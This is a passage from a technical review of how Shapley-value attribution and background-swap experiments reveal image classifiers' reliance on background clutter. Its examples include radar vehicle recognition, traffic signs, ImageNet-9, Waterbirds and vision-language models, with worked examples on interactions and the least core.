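Clutter received more credit than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the best test accuracy. Relying on clutter doesn't lower test accuracy, because each class has similar clutter in the training and test images. However, high accuracy doesn't require relying on clutter, since AM-CNN reached 97.2% with the smallest clutter share.

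The background share depends on whether the shadow counts as background. An ordinary object mask would include it there because it lies outside the vehicle, but its outline shows the vehicle's shape, and it moves with the vehicle to any new location. For MVGGNet, the background share is 34% excluding the shadow and 67% including it. Li and colleagues measure reliance on the wrong features by the clutter share alone, which makes sense here because the shadow is legitimate evidence. Even the longest and widest vehicle would cover only about 2% of the full image, so the vehicle gets far more credit per pixel than the clutter in every network.

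Training history also affects the clutter share. In the run that Li and colleagues plotted, A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early in training, which suggests that the network quickly learned differences in the background. ConvNeXt-Tiny was pretrained on ordinary photos. Without this pretraining, it relied on clutter even more, and its test accuracy was only 55%.

### Joint effects of vehicle and clutter

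Li and colleagues also calculated the interaction between each pair of regions. With three regions, a pair's interaction is the average of two joint effects, one with the third region hidden and one with it visible. In the invented example, with the shadow hidden, clutter adds 3 without the vehicle and 7 with it, a joint effect of 4. With the shadow visible, clutter adds 4 without the vehicle and 9 with it, a joint effect of 5. The interaction between clutter and vehicle is therefore 4.5.

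All 24 measured interactions were positive, so on average each region contributed more when another was visible. In every network except MVGGNet, the strongest interaction was between the vehicle and the clutter rather than between the vehicle and its shadow, even though the shadow also shows the vehicle's shape. For A-ConvNet, the interaction was 4.5 for vehicle and clutter, 1.6 for vehicle and shadow, and 1.1 for shadow and clutter.

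The sum of the two interactions that involve clutter measures how much the effect of clutter depends on the rest of the image. With three players, this sum equals the effect of clutter when it is added last minus its effect when it is added first. For A-ConvNet, the difference is 4.5 + 1.1 = 5.6, almost as large as clutter's average Shapley value of 5.8. Hiding the clutter in an intact image therefore lowers the logit considerably more than showing clutter alone raises it. A-ConvNet resembles classifier C from the earlier comparison, which needs the background to recognise the object with confidence. ConvNeXt-Tiny has a larger clutter share but a smaller difference (3.5), so its response to clutter depends less on the other regions.

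### Evening out the clutter's brightness

To find out which property of the clutter the networks use, Li and colleagues changed its brightness. They measure contrast by the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) in decibels:

SCR = 20 · log₁₀(mean brightness of vehicle / mean brightness of clutter)

In the training images, the class averages for contrast range from 9.3 for the BTR-70 to 16.7 for the ZSU-234. The averages in the test images differ from these by at most 0.7, and the classes are in almost the same order. A network could therefore rule out many classes from the contrast alone.

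Li and colleagues removed this clue from the training images. For each image, they drew a new ratio SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 and multiplied the clutter by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If the new ratio is 12, the clutter becomes 27% darker in a typical BTR-70 image and 73% brighter in a typical ZSU-234 image. The pattern of light and dark spots stays the same.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter share before | Clutter share after | Change in test accuracy (points) |
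|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 6.6% | −5.4 |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 11.2% | −6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 24.2% | −15.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 23.9% | −9.9 |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 22.5% | −5.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 36.9% | −9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.3% | −4.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 45.3% | −3.0 |

A-ConvNet's clutter share almost disappeared, so this network had relied mainly on contrast. The share fell when the researchers weakened a real background cue, which is the study's strongest evidence that the Shapley values respond to one. The interaction between vehicle and clutter also fell in all eight networks.

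The shares of the three largest networks barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that large networks memorise the texture of the clutter, which the adjustment leaves intact. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of texture or size. The three largest networks were pretrained on photos and the four smallest were not, so pretraining could also explain the difference. The adjustment may also leave some information about the class in the clutter's brightness. It evens out the ratio between vehicle and clutter, but the published averages imply that the vehicles' brightness differs between classes by a factor of up to about 1.4. The adjusted clutter would keep this difference, though the random choice of SCR′ partly obscures it.

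Test accuracy fell for every network. The test images still had their original clutter, so the networks lost a helpful clue and also had to classify images with brightness levels that were absent from training. The lower accuracy shows that the brightness of the ground still affected the adjusted networks, but it doesn't mean that they recognise vehicles less well in new places.

### Two regions and new scenes

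The same research group used a simpler version to evaluate a new network, HDANet, in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They divided each image into only two players, vehicle and clutter, and filled hidden regions with zeros. They trained on three vehicle classes imaged by radar on one grassland and tested on two others. They measured the clutter shares on the training images.

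HDANet learns a mask that suppresses the clutter inside the network. It also learns to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. SNINet and TDDA also learn similar features for altered copies, but without the mask. ECCNet uses a different mechanism to focus on parts of the image.

| Network | Image width in pixels | Clutter share | Accuracy on new grasslands |
|---|---|---|---|
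| HDANet | 128 | 15.4% | 94.8% |
| SNINet | 88 | 26.0% | 67.0% |
| A-ConvNet | 88 | 27.7% | 69.1% |
| TDDA | 128 | 34.5% | 73.1% |
| ECCNet | 64 | 46.7% | 76.9% |
| MVGGNet | 128 | 55.7% | 73.5% |

HDANet has both the smallest clutter share and by far the best accuracy, as one would expect if reliance on clutter causes errors in new places. The pattern is nearly reversed among the other five networks, where SNINet has the smallest clutter share and the worst accuracy, and ECCNet has the second-largest share and the best accuracy. These networks also differ in how well they recognise the vehicles themselves, so one can't predict from their clutter shares which will do best in new places.

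Comparing successive versions of HDANet gives better evidence about the effect of clutter. Adding the mask raised accuracy on the new grasslands from 87.1% to 92.3%, although results varied by several points between runs. Cropping is not a reliable remedy, as shown by the large share for ECCNet, which received the smallest images but still saw the ground next to the vehicle.

MVGGNet's clutter share is 55.7% in the two-region study and 34.2% in the three-region study, but this does not necessarily mean that the network relied more on clutter in the two-region study. The main difference is that the two-region study counts the shadow as clutter, because it locates the vehicle with a detector that marks unusually bright pixels. In the three-region study, clutter and shadow together received 67.0%, more than the 55.7% in the two-region study. The studies also differ in how they fill removed regions,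 and the zero fill hardly changes the shadow, while the noise fill does. The number of training classes (three instead of ten) and the radar angles differ too. There is no simple conversion between the two sets of results, because A-ConvNet's clutter share was lower with two regions (27.7%) than with three (35.9%).

### Training with replaced clutter

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also used three regions and the SARbake masks, but measured Shapley values on test images, using the network's confidence instead of the logit. In six networks, clutter contributed between 24.0 and 44.0 percentage points of confidence.

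A-ConvNet's value was 24.0, well below the 35.9% that Li and colleagues found, while AM-CNN's was 27.8, close to their 27.1%. A-ConvNet thus relied more on clutter than AM-CNN in Li and colleagues' study but less in the other. The two studies differ in the type of score, the choice of images and the training data, so a ranking of networks by clutter share may not hold outside the study that produced it.

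A network's Shapley values add up to the rise in its confidence when all regions are revealed, which cannot exceed 100 percentage points. Readers can use this limit to check the published numbers. The three values add up to between 97 and 99 for five of the six networks, but to 108.7 for MobileNetV2, so at least one of MobileNetV2's values is probably wrong.

Peng and colleagues then continued training the networks to produce the same features for each image and for a copy with the clutter replaced by black or random noise. Clutter's contribution fell to between 4.7 and 8.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary test images changed little, and the largest loss was 1.3 points.

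This training would, by design, produce part of the drop in the Shapley values. A network trained to ignore black or noisy clutter will respond little when an analyst hides the clutter with a similar fill, even if real clutter still affects it. However, Peng and colleagues provide independent evidence that the retrained networks rely less on clutter. Replacing the clutter with real clutter from elsewhere lowered accuracy by 48 to 73 points in the original networks, but by at most 5 in the retrained ones.

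Training on simulated images does not solve the problem either. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined a network trained on simulated radar images with a method meant to make it ignore differences between simulated and real data. SHAP maps of individual pixels still showed credit on the clutter. The maps are illustrations and do not measure credit for whole regions, so they do not show how large the effect was.

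### Rendered traffic signs

Researchers can weaken the link between background and class in the existing MSTAR images, but they cannot image the same vehicles again on different ground. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* by rendering their own pictures of German traffic signs. They were testing the common assumption that a good classifier gives little weight to the background.

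They created six datasets, each with 82 classes of sign, 500 training images per class and 600 test images per class. The datasets differ in only two ways:

- Background: In the correlated datasets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. A warning about wild animals has a natural background, and a warning about children has an urban one. Some signs can appear in both. In the uncorrelated datasets, the background is random.
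- Camera angle: The camera faces the sign directly, or its angle varies by a medium or high amount. In the medium setting, the sideways angle has a standard deviation of 13.3°, and in the high setting it is twice that.

The backgrounds come from 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas, so they are only a weak clue to the class. Knowing whether a scene is urban or natural can rule out roughly half of the classes at best, whereas the snow in the husky experiment identified the class completely.

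Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks (ConvNeXt-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet-50) on each dataset. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares 32 pixels wide and ran KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples and a baseline of zero. They compared the networks on the same 16,400 images, 200 per class, from the correlated test set with a frontal camera. The rendering software supplied an exact mask for every sign.

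#### The pixel ratio

The researchers call their score the pixel ratio, but they describe its denominator in two ways. In one description, they divide the positive attribution on the sign by the absolute attribution in the whole image. In the other, they divide it by the positive attribution in the whole image, which gives the object share.

As in the earlier bird photo example, negative attribution can make the two results differ by much more than the effects in this study. Comparisons between networks are still meaningful if the researchers used the same formula throughout, but a reader can't compare the ratios with object shares from other work.

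Random error may also lower the ratios, because a thousand samples for 49 squares is only about 20 per square, roughly half what DIANNA's default would provide. Averaging over thousands of images makes the mean more precise but does not remove this bias.

### The effect of correlated backgrounds

The table shows the average pixel ratios. A lower ratio means that more of the attribution falls on the background.

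| Network and camera variation in training | KernelSHAP, uncorrelated | KernelSHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
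| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50, none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50, high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

With KernelSHAP, training on correlated backgrounds lowered the ratio by 0.005 to 0.026 in eight of nine comparisons, all except ResNet-50 with high camera variation. A lower ratio would be expected if the networks had learned to use the background. Sielemann and colleagues consider the trend significant because the 95% confidence intervals for KernelSHAP are at most ±0.0035. However, each ratio comes from a single trained network, so these intervals cover variation between images but not between training runs. Retraining a network from a different random start might change its ratio by as much as the smaller differences. The agreement of eight comparisons out of nine is therefore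 better evidence than any one of them.

Grad-CAM showed a difference in the same direction as KernelSHAP in seven of the nine comparisons, and its largest difference was 0.128. But it gave ConvNeXt-Tiny a higher ratio than ConvNeXt-Small in every setting, while KernelSHAP gave it a lower one, so the two methods rank these networks' reliance on the background in opposite orders.

Camera variation had no clear effect. The researchers had expected networks trained on tilted signs to rely more on the signs' borders, but found only weak support for this.

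### Larger effects of network and shape

The choice of network changed the KernelSHAP ratio more than background correlation did. On the same training data, ResNet-50's ratio was 0.08 to 0.11 higher than those of the two ConvNeXts. ResNet-50 trained on correlated backgrounds still had a higher ratio than either ConvNeXt trained on uncorrelated ones. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 would therefore pass every ResNet-50 and fail every ConvNeXt, regardless of the training data.

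Sielemann and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters have lower ratios. But in their KernelSHAP results, the smaller of the two ConvNeXts had the lower ratio on all six datasets. Sampling error could also contribute to the gap between the networks, because KernelSHAP's estimates are noisier for some models than for others.

The shape of the sign mattered at least as much. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on correlated backgrounds with medium camera variation, the pixel ratio was 0.72 for rectangular signs, 0.65 for circular ones and 0.58 for triangular ones. The order stayed the same with grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 squares, so the coarse grid was not the only cause. But the pixel ratio is not corrected for size, and a triangle fills half of the smallest rectangle around it, while a circle fills 79%. If the signs have similar widths and heights, attribution spread uniformly over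 the image would produce the same order.

In a further experiment, Sielemann and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing the same signs under different training. They trained networks on signs of only one shape, with 25 classes each. The ratio rose in all nine cases, by 0.027 to 0.080. For triangular signs, ConvNeXt-Small's ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

The researchers' explanation is that a network trained on several shapes needs to see the sign's outline against the background, while a network trained only on triangles does not. Using the outline is a sensible way to recognise a sign, but it puts part of the credit outside the mask. Squares that cross the edge add to this effect, because the pixel ratio splits their credit by area. However, the single-shape networks also had fewer classes to distinguish and less than a third of the training images, so the experiment does not show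 how much of the increase comes from shape alone.

### Effects on accuracy

Networks trained on correlated backgrounds did slightly better on correlated test images than networks trained on uncorrelated backgrounds. The gain was at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of 49,200 images. It was consistent across networks and camera settings, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0001. This p-value is somewhat too low, because the test counts two stages of each training run as separate results.

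On uncorrelated test images, the networks trained on correlated backgrounds did worse, by 0.01 to 0.08 points. The background clue therefore helped only when it was reliable, and both the gain and the loss were tiny because all of the networks were more than 99% accurate. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attribution on the background is not in itself a sign of a bad classifier, and that developers should look for its cause. Their results support this conclusion for signs that the networks already recognise almost perfectly. A stronger background clue, or signs partly hidden by snow or fog, could produce much larger gains and losses.

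## Checking a map by changing the background

When a Shapley map attributes part of a classifier's "wolf" score to the snow in a photo, an analyst can test the attribution by pasting the wolf onto other backgrounds. If the map is right, the score should fall on grass and stay about the same on other snow. The analyst needs both versions because pasting leaves rough edges that can lower the score by themselves. Suppose the logit is 6 for the original photo, 5 for the wolf on other snow and 2 for the wolf on grass. Replacing snow with grass then accounts for a loss of 3, and the remaining loss of 1 comes from the pasting and the change of scene.

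Researchers change backgrounds in three main ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Test | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Train on ordinary images, then replace or remove the background in the test images | Does this classifier use the background? |
| Retraining | Train and test a new classifier on images without the object | Does the background contain information about the class? |
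| New scenes | Train on images from some places and test on images from others | Does using the background cause errors? |

Editing the background of the input image is the most direct check of a map, because the rest of the image and the classifier stay the same. Retraining produces a different classifier from the one the map explains. Testing in new scenes uses the same classifier, but the new images also differ in lighting, camera angle and sometimes the objects themselves.

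### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, their collection of photos in nine broad classes, to separate the effects of object and background. It has 450 test photos per class, in several versions:

- Background only: black or a copied strip of scenery covers the rectangle around the object.
- Silhouette: black covers the object along its outline.
- Object only: black covers the background.
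- Mixed-Same: the object appears on a background from another photo of its own class.
- Mixed-Rand: the object appears on a background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next: the object appears on a background from the next class in the list, so the backgrounds for each class consistently suggest the same wrong answer.

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference mostly excludes the effect of pasting. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet photos from the nine classes.

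| Test photos | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only (copied scenery) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original photos and Mixed-Rand, but they do not rely on the background equally. Mixed-Same shows that most of the ImageNet network's loss occurs even when the new background suits the object. An analyst who compared only the original photos and Mixed-Rand would miss this difference.

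Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on ImageNet makes the gap smaller. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on 16 times as many photos barely changed it.

They also measured how much the hole left by a removed object reveals about its class. The network trained on the nine classes scored 55.8% when black covered only the object's shape, but 34.0% when black covered the whole rectangle around it. Some of this difference may come from the scenery that the rectangle also hides. The rectangle's size is also a clue, since a network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on the backgrounds with copied scenery. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15% on them, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

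The effect for a particular pair of object and background can be much larger than the average gap of 6 or 14 points. The researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class.

Training a network on Mixed-Rand nearly removed the gap, with accuracies of 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. However, this network scored only 73.2% on the original photos, while one trained on the same number of original photos scored 86.0%. Gradient-based maps also highlighted more of the object after training on Mixed-Rand, as one would expect, but the paper shows this for only two photos.

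### Waterbirds, RIVAL10 and Hard ImageNet

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) also tested classifiers by editing selected objects out of the surroundings in photos and measuring how the output changed. One model's ability to outline sidewalks depended strongly on whether cars were visible.

The Waterbirds dataset, from 2020, combines photos of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water and land. Most birds in the training images appear on matching backgrounds. Researchers report accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy in one group is low. In a 2025 comparison by Janouskova and colleagues, a network with ordinary training scored 94.0% overall but only 80.8% in its worst group.

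RIVAL10 is a 2022 collection of photos from ten classes with object masks. Instead of replacing the background, its developers added noise to the object or to the background and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. This avoids pasting objects into new scenes but makes part of the photo look unnatural.

Hard ImageNet, also from 2022, contains 15 ImageNet classes whose backgrounds are strongly linked to the object. In *Segment to Recognize Robustly* (2024), Janouskova and colleagues trained separate networks on whole photos, on objects and on backgrounds from this collection. They added two test sets, one with unusual backgrounds and one with constant backgrounds.

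| Test photos | Whole photo | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Unusual backgrounds | 80.9% | 88.2% | 78.2% |
| Constant backgrounds | 89.7% | 95.8% | 66.5% |

The background network's score of 95.3% probably overstates how much information the scenery contains about the class. The network also scored 66.5% on constant backgrounds, which should carry little information, while guessing among 15 classes would score about 7%. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the shape and position of the missing object helped the network. The same clues probably contribute to the 95.3%.

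### Current vision and vision-language models

More recent training methods have not eliminated the background gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) trained on images paired with text. It trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output for the original ImageNet-9 photos. The background gap was 12.1 points for an encoder trained with InfoNCE and 11.1 points for one trained with SigLIP's method. Both are closer to the 14.3 points of the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes than to the 6.0 points of the one trained on ImageNet. Part of the gap may come from the linear classifier, because it was also trained on photos whose backgrounds predict which of the nine classes they belong to.

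*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, an encoder trained on many unlabeled images, has a larger gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's method uses one network to select the parts of the image that seem relevant, then masks everything else before a second network classifies the image. This reduced the gap to 2.4 points. On a version of Waterbirds with 200 species, the method scored 86.2%. Networks that applied a mask only after processing the whole image reached about 76%, even with a perfect mask, probably because they had already mixed background information into their representation of the bird.

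Bersch and colleagues moved objects into increasingly unrelated scenes and examined where one vision transformer went wrong. In some misclassified images, many of the patches inside the network still indicated the correct class. The correct class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes chose the second-ranked class raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose and tested the rule on the same images. For these errors, the network still detected the object, but the background may have interfered when the network combined the evidence.

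Changing the background can also alter a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, let two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP decline to classify the roughly 20% of Waterbirds images with the lowest confidence, measured as the difference between the two highest logits. The group of birds that the models answered least often had an answer rate 13 to 22 points below the average. When the researchers moved the same bird to a different type of background, confidence shifted more than when they moved it to another background of the same type. A test that counts only wrong answers would miss this form of background reliance.

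Results vary widely among models that answer questions in free text. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) masked everything in a photo except one object. LLaVA's accuracy at naming the object rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. The background thus seems to hurt LLaVA's accuracy and help InternVL's, though the unfamiliar masks may also have contributed to InternVL's drop.

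*Seeing without Looking* (2026) kept the scene and replaced the object instead. Six models were asked a question about the original object, to which "yes" was no longer the correct answer. They still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases, with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B at 35%. The models may have inferred the missing object from its surroundings, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would have the same effect.

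Cropping a photo to the object removes most of the background but also enlarges the object. In a 2025 paper, Janouskova and colleagues found that cropping to the detected object raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3% on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and places. A central crop, which doesn't require finding the object, raised it to 37.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from enlarging the object. To measure the effect of the background, an analyst needs to keep the object the same size.

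### Attribution maps on changed backgrounds

Accurate attribution maps should agree with the results of background swaps. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 3,600 ImageNet-9 photos, using five networks and five attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM. It measured the fraction of total attribution that fell outside the object mask. The study excluded SHAP and LIME because they do not produce smooth maps, so its results apply only indirectly to Shapley values.

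Both the maps and the background swaps showed that the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes relied more on the background than the one trained on ImageNet. With ScoreCAM, the background share was above 60% for the first network and below 40% for the second. Their background gaps, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, were 14.5 and 5.8 points. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the training set, but Xiao and colleagues found that the number of photos had little effect.

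The maps were less informative about individual backgrounds. For correctly classified photos, the background share stayed about the same whether the background matched the object, came from a random class or came from the next class. If a matching background helps the classifier, one would expect the background share to fall when the background no longer matches. However, selecting only correctly classified photos leaves out those in which the new background had the strongest effect.

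The background share was about 20% higher in misclassified photos. These maps explain the class the network predicted, not the correct one. If the network classifies a dog on a background from a fish photo as "fish", a map for "fish" should highlight the background. The higher share therefore does not necessarily mean that the network relied more on the background in general.

Even when the background was black or random noise, it received more than 30% of the attribution. Adhikari and colleagues consider this a fault of the attribution methods. Some of this attribution may be legitimate, because a plain background makes the object's outline easier to see. ResNet-50's accuracy also fell from 95.9% on the original photos to 88.1% on black backgrounds, so a black background is not neutral for the network. Blurry maps can also place attribution beyond the object's edge.

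A Shapley map with a black baseline would give an entirely black background no credit, even if the classifier uses it, for the same reason that it misses reliance on a night sky.

### Radar images with the vehicle removed

On radar images, retraining shows how much information the surroundings contain. Shaya obtained the 73.3% accuracy for MSTAR without the vehicle by training and testing a ConvNeXt-Small network on images of 128 by 128 pixels with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, which left only a frame 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was 74.9% when the zeroed square was 64 by 64 pixels. The clutter therefore contains information about the class even at a distance from the vehicle.

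Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicles in five scenes. These vehicles are not always in the middle of the image, so the test used an 80-pixel square positioned on each vehicle. The last column of the table shows results for networks trained on images from sandstone and bare ground and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. All figures are averages over three training runs.

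| Visible in training and test | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background outside the square | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The position of the square could have revealed the class if some vehicles tended to appear in certain parts of the image. To check this, Shaya trained a network on the map of hidden and visible pixels, without any radar data. Its accuracy was 5.2%, above the 2.5% expected from guessing but far below 63.3%, so position explains little of the result. All squares were the same size, so they could not reveal the vehicle's size.

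Nearly identical images in the training and test sets may also explain part of the 63.3%. The official split of ATRNet-STAR assigns images to the two sets at random, and images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles look almost the same. The network may therefore recognise particular patches of ground instead of learning a general link between terrain and vehicle type.

Results in new scenes support this interpretation. The network that received only the background scored 75.6% on unseen images from its training scenes but 6.9% in new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in all three types of scene. The background is therefore a shortcut that helps in familiar scenes but lowers accuracy in new ones.

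However, most of the drop in accuracy in new scenes remains when the network receives only the square around the vehicle. Its accuracy then fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. With full images, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Part of the remaining drop could come from the background, because the square also contains ground. The median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area. Other differences between the scenes may also contribute.

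#### SARATR-X

Shaya tested whether a network pretrained on radar images focuses more on vehicles than one pretrained on photos. The radar network, SARATR-X, had learned to fill in missing parts of about 180,000 radar images. Its accuracy on full images was almost the same as ConvNeXt's, but it did better without the vehicle, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% with only the square around the vehicle.

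Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the retraining test shows only that SARATR-X can extract more information from the background when nothing else is available. The scene change gives some evidence about how much each network uses the background, because removing it raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0. However, the 1.3-point difference is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs (each accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.9 points), and it also comes from retrained networks. A better test would be to take the two networks trained on full images and swap the clutter in the images they are given.

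#### Masking without retraining

Belloni and colleagues masked parts of the input to a network trained on full MSTAR images. According to Shaya, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they masked the clutter and to 27% when they masked the vehicle. Shaya's retrained networks gave very different results for the same kinds of change.

| MSTAR images | Trained network, altered input (Belloni and colleagues) | Network retrained on each type of image (Shaya) |
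|---|---|---|
| Full | 98% | 99.1% |
| Clutter removed | 33% | 98.5% |
| Vehicle removed | 27% | 74.9% |

The vehicle alone contains enough information for almost perfect accuracy, but the network trained on full images could not use it well when the clutter was masked. The network may have relied on the clutter, or the masked images may have been too unlike its training images. Replacing the clutter with other clutter keeps the image more realistic than masking it. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues did this and found accuracies of 50–60%, which is stronger evidence that the network used the clutter.

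### Comparing the tests with Shapley shares

On MSTAR, both the tests and the Shapley values show that clutter matters. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across the eight networks Li and colleagues tested. Retraining cannot explain this range, because the networks all trained on the same collection and had the same clutter information available. Shapley values for each trained network can show how much it uses this information.

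Accuracies from retraining also don't measure each region's share of the credit. On MSTAR, retraining on the vehicle alone gives 98.5% accuracy, and retraining on the background alone gives 74.9%. These add up to more than 100% because the two regions provide partly duplicate information. Shapley values divide the credit for duplicate information between the regions.

A background swap and a Shapley share can give different results without either being wrong. The swap measures the loss when the whole object is visible, and for the invented classifiers A, B and C this loss differed threefold at the same background share. An analyst can calculate the loss from the same model runs to predict the effect of removing the background. Swapping the background may have a larger effect than removing it, because the new background can support a wrong class. This may be why, in the radar study by Peng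 and colleagues, real clutter from elsewhere lowered the networks' accuracy by more points than the original clutter had contributed to their confidence.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examines effects that occur only in incomplete images. The method takes two photos with the same object and different backgrounds, reveals both gradually, and records the difference between their scores at each stage. If the complete photos get nearly the same score, any earlier differences count as "fragility". Otherwise, differences in the same direction as the final one count as "evidence", and differences in the opposite direction count as "contradiction".

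In tests of 72 models on ImageNet-9, changing only how the photos were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence hardly changed, but the fragility more than quadrupled. Shapley calculations also use incomplete images, so they could give credit to a background that makes no difference in the complete photo. This may explain some maps that highlight the background even though swapping it has no effect, but the study did not test this for Shapley values on photos.

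High background shares do not always lead to errors in new settings, either, as the nearly perfect accuracy in the traffic-sign study shows.

### Separate models for object and background

Suppressing the background entirely can reduce accuracy when the surroundings are useful. In *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, Janouskova and colleagues propose S2R2, which uses a segmentation model to find the object, then classifies the object and background with separate networks and combines their outputs with a simple rule. If the segmentation fails, S2R2 uses a network trained on whole photos.

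S2R2 was tested on Spawrious, a set of generated dog photos in which each breed's typical background changes between training and test. A network trained on whole photos scored 38.7%, the object network 95.4% and the combination 88.4%. Including the misleading background therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but the combination still did much better than the network trained on whole photos.

On FungiTastic, the combination scored 46.7%, compared with 44.0% for the object network and 43.5% for the network trained on whole photos. However, combining two networks trained on whole photos gave 47.8%, so the gain may come from using two networks rather than from separating object and background.

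Separate networks also let a user see when the prediction depends mainly on the background. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating a mushroom if the object network is uncertain, however confident the background network is.

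## When a background score misleads

A Shapley value is an average over many partly hidden versions of a photo. It can therefore be positive for a background that lowers the score of the complete photo. Suppose a photo shows an object with two parts, such as a cat's head and body, on a background. The "cat" logit depends on what is visible:

| Visible regions | Logit |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One object part | 1 |
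| Background | 2 |
| One object part and background | 3 |
| Both object parts | 6 |
| Everything | 5 |

The background adds 2 to the logit if it appears first, 2 if it appears after one object part, and −1 if it appears last. These positions are equally likely, so its Shapley value is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1. Each of the two object parts gets 2, so the background's share is 20%. Removing the background from the full photo raises the logit from 5 to 6, but an analyst would probably conclude from the 20% share that the background supports the prediction a little.

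In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the otherwise complete image lowers the score for the class. This is the only requirement, so the region may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged when less of the image is visible.

### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with the least core, another way to divide the same total. It comes from the study of teams whose members might leave if they could earn more on their own. Each region i receives a number x_i, and a coalition's shortfall is its score minus the sum of its regions' numbers. The least core contains every allocation that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

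minimise ε, subject to Σ_{i in N} x_i = v(N) and Σ_{i in S} x_i ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

If the fully hidden image has a score other than zero, the analyst first subtracts that score from all the others.

In the example, the two object parts score 6 together, so they must receive at least 6 − ε, and the background must receive at least 2 − ε. The shares sum to 5, so 8 − 2ε can be at most 5, and the smallest possible ε is 1.5. The object parts then receive 4.5 together and the background receives 0.5. That is half the background's Shapley value but still positive, so the least core also doesn't show that removing the background would help.

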